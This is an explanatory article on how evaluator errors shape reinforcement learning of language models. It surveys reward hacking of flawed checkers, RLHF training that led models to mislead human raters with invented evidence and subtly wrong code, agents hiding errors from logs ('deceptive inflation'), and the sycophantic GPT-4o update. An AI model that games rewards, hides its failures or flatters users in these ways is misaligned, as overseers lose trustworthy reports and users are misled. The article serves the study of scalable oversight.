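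### Nine AI judges, two votes

Developers increasingly use panels of AI models as evaluators, often choosing models from different companies in the hope that they will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

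The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel of nine was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than the 71.8% its best member achieved alone. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

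Unanimous judgments were also less reliable than they appeared. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items they all agreed on.

Ambiguity explains only part of this result. Some of the items are ambiguous, and the majority of 100 people may not always be right, but the panel was still worth just 2.7 judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly helped. Kohli estimated that panels of people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, but this figure is rougher because it treated the annotators as interchangeable.

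Newer models have the same problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Item difficulty does not seem to explain the correlation, which barely changed on these pairs when the researchers adjusted for how difficult a group of smaller models found each item. The experiment did not identify the cause.

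Mixing stronger and weaker judges made the errors more independent. A panel of six leading models and five small open ones had 3.8 effective votes, yet its majority was right slightly less often than the majority of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). A developer can raise the effective number of votes by adding worse judges, because it measures how much judges' errors overlap and not how accurate the judges are.

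Adding people to an AI panel would help to the extent that they catch errors the AI judges miss. The choice of people may matter, because *Whose Gold?* found that three AI judges agreed with the majority of a crowd 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the majority of a group of experts. If the judges and the crowd share some blind spots, combining them would leave the resulting errors in the reward signal. Random errors mostly slow a policy's learning, according to Gupta and Joshi, but errors that the policy can learn to trigger may do lasting damage.

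## Do an evaluator's errors slow training or change its result?

An evaluator's errors can either slow training or change its result, depending mainly on whether the policy can learn to trigger them. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically when random errors only slow training and when they reverse it.

### Youden's index and the direction of training

Youden's index, J, is the share of good outputs that an evaluator approves minus the share of bad outputs that it approves. The statistician William Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests. A perfect evaluator has a J of 1. An evaluator that approves 70% of good outputs and 70% of bad ones has a J of 0, and so does one that tosses a coin. If J is negative, the evaluator approves a larger share of bad outputs than of good ones.

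Rad and colleagues analysed training on groups of answers that a checker scores 1 or 0. Suppose that a share *p* of the answers is bad, and that the checker approves good answers with probability *a* and bad ones with probability *b*. Then J = a − b, and the average reward is:

q = a(1 − p) + bp = a − Jp

The spread of the rewards, measured by their standard deviation, is:

σ = √(q(1 − q))

Training scores each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the average, divided by the spread. Good answers earn *a* on average and bad ones earn *b*, so their average advantages are:

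- good: (a − q)/σ = Jp/σ
- bad: (b − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ

Subtracting one from the other gives J/σ. The spread σ is always positive, so the sign of J sets the direction of training. Good answers become more common if J is above 0 and less common if it is below 0. If J is exactly 0, the policy only drifts.

In this example, an evaluator approves 90% of good outputs and 60% of bad ones, and half of the policy's outputs are bad. The last column shows what happens if the policy switches to subtler mistakes that the same evaluator approves 95% of the time.

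| | Perfect evaluator | 90% of good, 60% of bad | 90% of good, 95% of bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.3 | −0.05 |
| Average reward, q | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.925 |
| Spread, σ | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Advantage of good over bad, J/σ | 2 | 0.69 | −0.19 |

Training makes the policy worse in the last column because the policy's mistakes are different from those in the middle column, not because the evaluator is more careless. J depends on both the evaluator and the outputs it judges, so a value measured on one set of outputs may not hold for another.

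This matters even if the policy doesn't switch completely, because J reaches zero once about 86% of the bad outputs are of the subtler kind. Subtle mistakes earn above-average rewards from the start, since they have a 95% chance of approval and the average output has a 75% chance. Rad and colleagues' model leaves this out because it gives every bad output the same chance of approval.

In the simplest version of the model, the share of bad outputs changes at a rate proportional to:

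−(J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Learning is therefore slow when nearly all the outputs are good or nearly all are bad. A policy that never produces a good answer to a problem learns nothing from it, however accurate the evaluator. But if the policy sometimes succeeds and J stays above zero, the share of bad outputs eventually falls towards zero. Rad and colleagues conclude that the evaluator's errors then slow training but don't change its result.

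### Testing the prediction on code

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each program against a set of tests, then deliberately corrupted the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. These are the results after 1,410 training steps, averaged over five runs:

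| J | Bad programs approved | Good programs rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Training moved in the predicted direction in every row. It is less clear whether noise leaves the final result unchanged, because the runs with noisier evaluators were still behind when training stopped. Rad and colleagues say they can't tell from these runs where the scores would have ended up.

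The two rows with a J of 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives, and Rad and colleagues advise developers to be especially wary of false positives. But their formula implies that which error does more harm depends on how many of the policy's outputs are bad. When 87% are bad, as at the start of this experiment, J/σ is about 1.6 for the evaluator whose only error is rejecting good programs and 0.7 for the one whose only error is approving bad programs. When 10% are bad, the order reverses, with 0.7 for the first evaluator and 1.8 for the second. Random false positives should therefore do more harm than random false negatives when the policy is weak, and less when it is strong.

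Random errors can also change the result if developers penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, as they often do to keep training stable. The policy then settles where the penalty balances the push from the rewards. A lower J generally weakens that push, so the policy settles with more bad outputs, and further training doesn't remove them.

### How much random error can training tolerate?

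Some policies can learn even when many of their rewards are wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of a set of maths questions, which lowers J to 0.2. A Qwen2.5-7B model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard test, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. When half the rewards were reversed, which lowers J to 0, the model failed to learn, as the theory predicts.

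Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, collapsed with only 30% of the rewards reversed. J was 0.4, so the theory predicted that the model would still learn, but more slowly. Whether training collapses also depends on something about the model that J doesn't capture.

How errors are distributed within a group of answers also affects the result. According to Gupta and Joshi, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing every verdict in up to 15% of groups lowered the best score by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Judging by J alone, reversing 15% of groups should have done more harm, because J is 0.7 with 15% of verdicts reversed and 0.8 with 10%.

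A likely reason is that reversing individual verdicts gives different rewards to equally good answers. If all eight answers in a group are correct and the checker rejects all of them, they earn equal rewards and the policy learns nothing. If it rejects only one, that answer gets an advantage of about −2.6, and training strongly penalizes a correct answer.

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that four earlier analyses of noise treat errors as independent. Gupta and Joshi cite its estimate that a checker's failures on eight answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.53. By the formula for correlated raters, those eight verdicts carry as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 1.7 independent ones, although some of the correlation may only reflect the question's difficulty. Gupta and Joshi found no research on how such correlations interact with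 group size.

Results from Qwen models also need caution. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the test problems. When a Qwen model scores well after training on noisy rewards, the rewards may therefore have contributed less than it seems.

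### Approving answers that are nearly right

Egashira and colleagues tested systematic errors, where the policy's own learning can change J. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these answers perfectly, so they could add one kind of error at a time and still track how many answers were really correct.

One of their evaluators approved any answer within 10% of the right one. The sum above equals 79.637, so it would accept anything from about 71.7 to 87.6. It could reject wild guesses but couldn't distinguish a close answer from the correct one. This is a simple model of an evaluator with limited resolution.

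Both models were right about 20% of the time at the start. The table shows how often they were right on new sums after training with different evaluators:

| Evaluator | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Approves half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Approves answers within 10% | 69.2% | 54.3% |
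| Approves any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Approves any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Approving nearly right answers did far more damage than approving half of all wrong answers at random. The models improved at first, and their remaining mistakes moved closer to the correct answers. By about step 50 of 500, the evaluator was approving nearly all wrong answers. Almost every answer in a group then earned the same reward, and progress stopped.

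The evaluator approved every right answer throughout, but the share of wrong answers it approved rose towards 100%, so Youden's index (J) fell to about zero. Rad and colleagues' formula still describes the direction of training at each moment, but the starting value of J doesn't predict the result, because training changes J.

This happens once the policy improves enough that its remaining mistakes are too small for the evaluator to detect. The harm extends beyond the mistakes the evaluator was already missing when training began. The evaluator was approving nearly all of OLMo3-7B's answers while almost half of them were wrong.

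A model that starts out better may even get worse during training. When Egashira and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B that had already learned to follow instructions, most tolerances for nearly right answers made its accuracy fall. Its accuracy levelled off only when the evaluator accepted just those answers within 0.01% of the correct value. They suggest that the model could already produce nearly right answers, so rewarding them did little to improve it.

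### Why the initial error rate misled

Egashira and colleagues halved the range of acceptable errors, so that the evaluator approved wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, or only if they were slightly too low. This evaluator made fewer errors at the start than the one that accepted errors in either direction, but both models did worse with it, especially OLMo3-7B.

If an evaluator accepts answers slightly above or below the correct one, the correct answer is still the safest target. But if it accepts only answers between the correct one and 10% above it, a model that can't calculate exactly does better to aim a little high. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this is why training with the one-sided rule produced a systematic bias.

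The keyword rules show that an error's effect depends heavily on the behaviour that comes with it. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened its answers with the word and then usually worked through the sum properly. A model rewarded for "python" wrote Python code that nobody ran, followed by an invented result, such as −33.054 for the sum above.

Egashira and colleagues predict such differences using conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that outputs containing the trigger would get from a perfect evaluator. Suppose that two answers in a group of four are right, so that right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones have −1. The conditional advantage is 1 if the trigger appears only in the right answers, 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong answer, and −1 if it appears only in the wrong ones.

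They then ran the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases as triggers, training OLMo3-7B once for each phrase. These four show the pattern:

| Phrase that earns approval | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Share of right answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
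| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but one was twice as common at the start. The model that earned approval for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was rarer and tended to appear in wrong answers, so the model stopped using it before it became common.

Some systematic errors did little harm because they were hard to exploit. One evaluator approved any output whose length fell within a narrow range. The models had trouble reliably producing outputs in that range, so in most cases the error only slowed their learning.

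Systematic false negatives were also mostly harmless. When the evaluator rejected every answer in English, Qwen3-1.7B learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo3-7B learned to insert repeated words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at the sums. A policy can usually recover from this kind of error if it can find a form of good output that the evaluator accepts, but it has nothing to learn from if the evaluator rejects every answer on a whole subject.

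Using a perfect evaluator on every tenth step prevented most of the plateaus. Preventing the "python" collapse required using one on every second step, and the models usually kept producing the triggers alongside correct work.

Egashira and colleagues found the same broad pattern in a model with 32 billion parameters, although they trained it for only 250 steps. All of these experiments used simple arithmetic and rules the researchers made up. Real evaluators may have several weaknesses at once, and those weaknesses may vary with the question.

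### A weak test suite that did little harm

Zhang's study of the MBPP programming tasks used naturally occurring errors. Zhang fixed the main comparison and the standard for judging it before collecting the results. Five runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 tasks with the original tests, and five used the larger suite on the same tasks. Each run lasted 400 steps.

The models trained with the weak tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward than the others. On new tasks, they scored only 0.20 points lower. The upper bound on the estimated loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points Zhang had set as the largest acceptable loss.

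Errors were common on the tasks with weak tests. On the tasks that Zhang had flagged before training, 45.9% of the programs that earned reward failed the larger suite, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. Across all tasks, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last.

Zhang also found that the models produced the same kinds of wrong output before training. The weak tests missed these mistakes, but the policy doesn't seem to have learned to make more of them. When correct and wrong programs both passed the tests, training favoured neither.

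Two other small models gave broadly similar results. Zhang trained them for 800 steps to see whether the problem would grow with time, and it did not. For one model, however, the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four percentage points.

The small loss is less reassuring than it sounds, because training improved the models' scores on new tasks by only 1.6 to 2.9 points. A loss of 0.75 points would be a large part of that gain, and a loss within the 1.5-point margin could have been most of it. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the programs were short, so Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks.

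### Why the experiments disagree

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that the rate of an error matters less than whether the policy can find it and repeat it. This accounts for most of the apparent contradictions:

| Kind of error | Examples | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Verdicts reversed by chance | Slower learning, and a lower final score if training is short or the policy must stay near its starting point |
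| Systematic, and the policy can trigger it | Approval for "python" or for nearly right answers | A plateau or collapse |
| Systematic, but the policy cannot trigger it | Weak tests for particular tasks, wrong answer keys | A gradual loss, or none that researchers could detect |

Exploiting a gap in one MBPP task's tests helps little on the next task, because the policy would have to learn a separate wrong program for each gap. But a keyword or a nearly right answer earns approval on every question, so each success reinforces a habit that also succeeds on the others.

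Wrong answer keys can do more damage than Zhang's weak tests. Gupta and Joshi report that *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaced correct answers in a key with the model's own mistakes. Average accuracy on five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of it was meant to be wrong, though 16.4% of those answers turned out to be right. A correction designed for random noise didn't help, even when the researchers gave it the true error rates.

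Policies have also learned to exploit weaknesses that nobody planted. In one study from the survey, an AI judge tended to approve phrases that often introduce reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to give empty answers, which the judge approved.

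Training with a fairly accurate judge can still make a policy worse. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which judges that were right 81% of the time or less left a policy worse than it started, while judges that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. If half the answers are good, 81% accuracy corresponds to a J of 0.62. That would be ample for learning if the errors were random, so it's likely that either they weren't random or J fell during training.

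The evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also note that no theory comparable to Rad and colleagues' yet covers errors the policy can exploit.

### When an accurate evaluator teaches slowly

An evaluator can rank every output correctly and still give the policy little to learn from. Suppose a reward model scores all of the policy's usual outputs between 0.50 and 0.52 and uses the rest of the scale for outputs the policy almost never produces. Even if the ranking is perfect, the policy gains very little reward by moving from a worse output to a better one.

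Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from their mean. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to:

variance^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The result holds no matter how accurately the reward model ranks the outputs.

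Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model to stand in for human preferences. They made a version of it that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave the outputs similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. Another reward model ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own outputs correctly, but its scores had a variance of 0.630. The less accurate model improved the policy considerably faster over six passes through the training data, even as measured by the simulated preferences.

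Accuracy still matters if training runs longer. With an inaccurate reward model, the policy's true quality stops improving sooner and may fall, because some of what earns reward isn't really better. Variance and accuracy together predicted early improvement better than either did alone.

Poor perception can also slow training. If β, the strength of a rater's perception in Xing's formula, falls from 1 to 0.1 and the rater has no bias, a reward model fitted to the votes will shrink every difference in quality to a tenth of its size. The variance of its rewards falls to a hundredth, and Razin and colleagues' minimum training time rises by a factor of about 4.6.

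Developers can restore the variance by rescaling the scores, and dividing the scores by the spread within each group has a similar effect. But the bias η doesn't shrink when β does. If raters like a confident tone, rescaling increases the reward for tone along with the reward for quality.

Razin and colleagues also prove that the best reward model for one policy may be a poor one for another. A reward model that separates terrible answers from mediocre ones is useful for training a weak policy, but it may give nearly the same score to every answer from a policy that is already good. An evaluator that works well early in training can therefore work poorly later.

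### From automatic checkers to human raters

The algebra of Youden's index applies to any kind of evaluator, including people who approve or reject outputs, provided their approval rates stay the same. It also extends to simple comparisons in which a rater decides separately whether each of two outputs is acceptable and tosses a coin when the verdicts match. The rater's chance of choosing a good output over a bad one is then (1 + J)/2, or 65% when J is 0.3.

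The experiments are harder to apply to people. Gupta and Joshi's survey mostly leaves out reward models trained on human preferences, and Egashira and colleagues used fixed rules, whereas people tire and change. Experiments that train models on people's ratings provide more direct evidence, but what follows is mostly inferred from the automatic checkers.

Raters' inconsistency may offer some protection against a model learning to exploit their errors. When Egashira and colleagues made their evaluator approve "python" only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, presumably because correct answers earned more. A trick that works on only some raters might fail for the same reason. But combining ratings can remove this protection. If each of five raters independently has an 80% chance of approving a trick, a majority will approve it 94% of the time.

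A reward model can have a similar effect. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the more confident of two equally good answers. Any one vote is hard to predict, but the fitted reward model will give confident answers a bonus of about 0.4 every time, so the policy can reliably earn more reward by sounding confident.

People can also notice when training goes wrong. An attentive rater would probably object if a chatbot started repeating its instructions or answering every question with "Thought Process:", and the developer could then change the guidelines or collect new ratings. That makes a complete collapse less likely while people still look at the outputs. A plateau like the one caused by nearly right answers would be harder to spot, because the outputs would look good and the ratings would be high.

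## What do models learn from people who cannot see their errors?

When people cannot see an error, training on their approval may make it more common or replace it with one that is harder to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by measuring how well people judged a model's work before and after RLHF. People approved more of the outputs after RLHF, but the outputs were barely more accurate.

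### More approval, but few more right answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks with known answers, so they could measure correctness separately from approval. In the reading task, the model picked one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote Python programs for problems with an average of 34 tests each.

For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of answers and arguments from this task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they used a rule that imitated raters. In a pilot, raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the rule rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's verdicts correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 between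 raters.

Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

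| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate, in the last row, rose by about 24 points for reading and 18 for programming. These rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the mix of questions cannot explain the rise.

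With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than a coin toss. If half the answers were right, an error rate of 58.5% corresponds to a Youden's index of 1 − 2 × 0.585 = −0.17, compared with 0.14 before training. Further training on those verdicts would have made right answers rarer. (Some of this may come from counting "unsure" as a rejection.)

The raters used the full three minutes on answers from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained version, so they had not become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for actual correctness instead, its accuracy improved and it misled people far less often.

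### Persuasive habits

Before training, the model often argued badly for wrong answers. It might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, or quote something irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

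Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards they could pass all three to five of the rater's tests. On one problem, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, whereas the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the rater's first test. The trained model also made fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list, and it wrote more tangled code, which made raters rely on their tests.

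As with the robot hand, all of this can happen without the model intending to deceive. If wrong answers score higher when they cite a statistic, training will make statistics more common, whether or not the model represents them as false.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It scored 99.3% (chance is 50%) at spotting flawed code from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write such code, but it did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained model. This may be because the RLHF-trained model had no internal state corresponding to deception, but the experiment did not establish why.

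### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and concluded that flaws in the set-up may have caused much of the effect. In the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The policy saw only the start of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of these extracts lacked the information needed to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the policy learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

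They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they hid the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. Access to the passages therefore accounts for most of the gain, but the choice of model or prompt also mattered.

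The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many companies also have to shorten long texts, and that it withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. The 2024 paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

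The reading result is therefore limited to training in which the reward model cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the policy usually cannot either, so the policy can increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive. It is poor evidence about training in which both models have access to the relevant facts.

The programming result is less doubtful. The policy saw incomplete versions of roughly a third of the problems, and a limit on the length of its programs may have encouraged dense code. Still, the critics would be "somewhat surprised" if these flaws explained most of the effect. They re-ran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human study.

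Another objection is that Wen and colleagues did not vary the raters' skill or the time limit. People without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so humans could detect those errors, and raters might have caught many more of them in half an hour. Both policies were also small open models from 2023, with 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about current systems.

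*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of responses that got the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, a 48% increase. In one set of tests, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). The ratings do not show whether evaluators missed the misleading language or did not mind it.

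### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

More time does not help an evaluator who has no access to the relevant facts. An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and show its user only a short log. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out mathematically what RLHF teaches in this situation.

In their model, the evaluator sees some of what happened and forms a belief about the rest. The evaluator then judges the behaviour by its expected value, given that belief. Standard RLHF treats this as a judgement of what really happened. With enough comparisons, it trains the policy to maximise apparent value (V_obs) instead of real value (V). The two are related as follows:

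V_obs − V = E⁺ − E⁻

E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the policy's behaviour, counting cases without an overestimate as zero. E⁻ is the same average for underestimates.

Suppose one policy has the highest real value, another has the highest apparent value, and neither is best on both measures. If training replaces the first with the second, apparent value goes up and real value goes down, so both sides of the equation increase. The evaluator must therefore overestimate more, underestimate less, or both. Lang and colleagues prove this for cases where the same events always look the same to the evaluator.

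They call the two possible failures deceptive inflation and overjustification. In deceptive inflation, the policy makes its work look better than it is. In overjustification, it gives up real value to stop the evaluator from underestimating it. For example, a doctoral student might spend a whole weekly meeting proving how much they did last week and leave no time to plan the next week.

One of their examples shows both failures. An AI assistant has installed a graphics driver and can now stop or try to install a second program. Stopping is worth 1 in total, and a successful installation is worth 11. A failed installation is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −5 if the assistant hides it, because the user dislikes hidden errors.

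The evaluator sees only the log. A success always appears in it, but a hidden failure looks the same as stopping, since in both cases the log doesn't mention the second program. If the evaluator thinks there is a probability *s* that such a log conceals a failure, its apparent value is:

−5s + 1(1 − s) = 1 − 6s

The table compares two situations. In one, the installation has a 50% chance of success and *s* is 0.5. In the other, it has a 10% chance of success and the evaluator is more suspicious, with *s* at 0.9.

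| What the assistant does | Real value, 50% chance | Apparent value, 50% chance | Real value, 10% chance | Apparent value, 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries, and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50%, the best choice is to attempt the task and leave any errors visible. But hiding errors has a higher apparent value (0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × −2 = 4.5), so RLHF favours hiding them, which is called deceptive inflation.

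When the chance of success is 10%, the assistant should stop. But the suspicious evaluator would take the log left by stopping as a sign of a hidden failure, so RLHF favours overjustification: the assistant makes an attempt that will probably fail because it leaves a clear record.

Suspicion has to be very strong before it discourages hiding. The evaluator scores a hidden failure higher than an open one whenever 1 − 6*s* is greater than −4, which is true for any *s* below about 0.83. An evaluator who is 80% sure that the log conceals a failure will still give the assistant a higher score for hiding it than for showing it.

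Lang and colleagues define deceptive inflation by its effects on the evaluator's beliefs and on apparent value, so it does not depend on intent.

The calculation also assumes that the evaluator's suspicion stays the same. If the assistant always tried the installation and hid its failures, an evaluator who found this out would raise *s* to 1, and hiding would then score worse than showing the error. But the evaluator needs later feedback about what was missing from the logs to find this out.

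### Interpreting feedback through the evaluator's beliefs

Developers may be able to correct for an evaluator's mistakes if they know what the evaluator believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thought had happened. A rater who approved OpenAI's robot hand because it seemed to be holding the ball meant to reward grasping, so training should reward grasping and not the misleading pose.

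They represent each output as a list of features, such as whether a program is valid and whether it has a security hole. Suppose a rater gives 1 to a valid program that seems safe, and −4 to an equally valid program in which they notice a hole. Noticing the hole therefore lowers the rater's score by 5. If the developers know that the first program also had a hole, which the rater missed, they can correct its score from 1 to −4.

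This fails if the rater never notices security holes. The ratings are then consistent with any value for holes, even a positive one, so training could reward them.

Developers would need to know which features the rater cares about, which features each output actually has, and which ones the rater believes it has. The rater must also notice each kind of flaw at least some of the time. Knowing what each output contains is difficult, and a developer who could list every security hole would have little need for the rater to find them.

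Lang and Forré suggest that developers could avoid writing out these lists by using the internal representations of a highly capable model. A second model would represent the rater's beliefs. This could be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version that may have similar blind spots. The plan depends on the capable model recognising flaws that people miss, and on the second model missing the same flaws as the rater. Lang and Forré call the plan preliminary and have not tested it.

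Lang and colleagues had tried a simpler correction on simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. It produced the best policy in three of four cases where standard RLHF did not. They attributed one of those three results, for the installation with a 10% chance of success, to luck. When the chance was 50%, the correction failed and the assistant still hid its errors. A successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the evaluator's feedback was not enough to determine how much the evaluator valued each kind of success.

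### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also acknowledges that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

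OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. These results supported the release, but none of the evaluations that OpenAI ran before releasing a model specifically measured sycophancy.

OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model before release, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

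Accounts differ on how clearly the testers identified the problem. OpenAI says they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises the same investigation and says management approved the release to prioritise engagement.

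On either account, the launch was mainly a failure to heed people who had noticed something wrong. If OpenAI is right that they could not say exactly what the problem was, their perception was limited too, which probably made them easier to overrule.

The users' ratings had a different weakness. Someone who enjoys flattery may recognise it and still press thumbs-up, so the rating reflects what they want, not a failure to notice the flattery. But a user rating one reply cannot easily tell how months of such replies will affect their judgement or mood. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

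OpenAI has since promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the A/B tests look good.

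## Is checking easier than producing, and does it stay so?

An evaluator does not have to be as good at a task as the policy it judges if recognising good work is easier than producing it. Few people can think of an English word with three double letters in a row, but anyone who sees "bookkeeper" can tell that it qualifies. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) gives the examples of Sudoku and crosswords, which take a long time to solve and almost no time to check. If most work were like this, people could supervise models far more capable than themselves. Models often check better than they produce, but stronger models' errors are harder to catch.

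### Christiano's argument and Wentworth's reply

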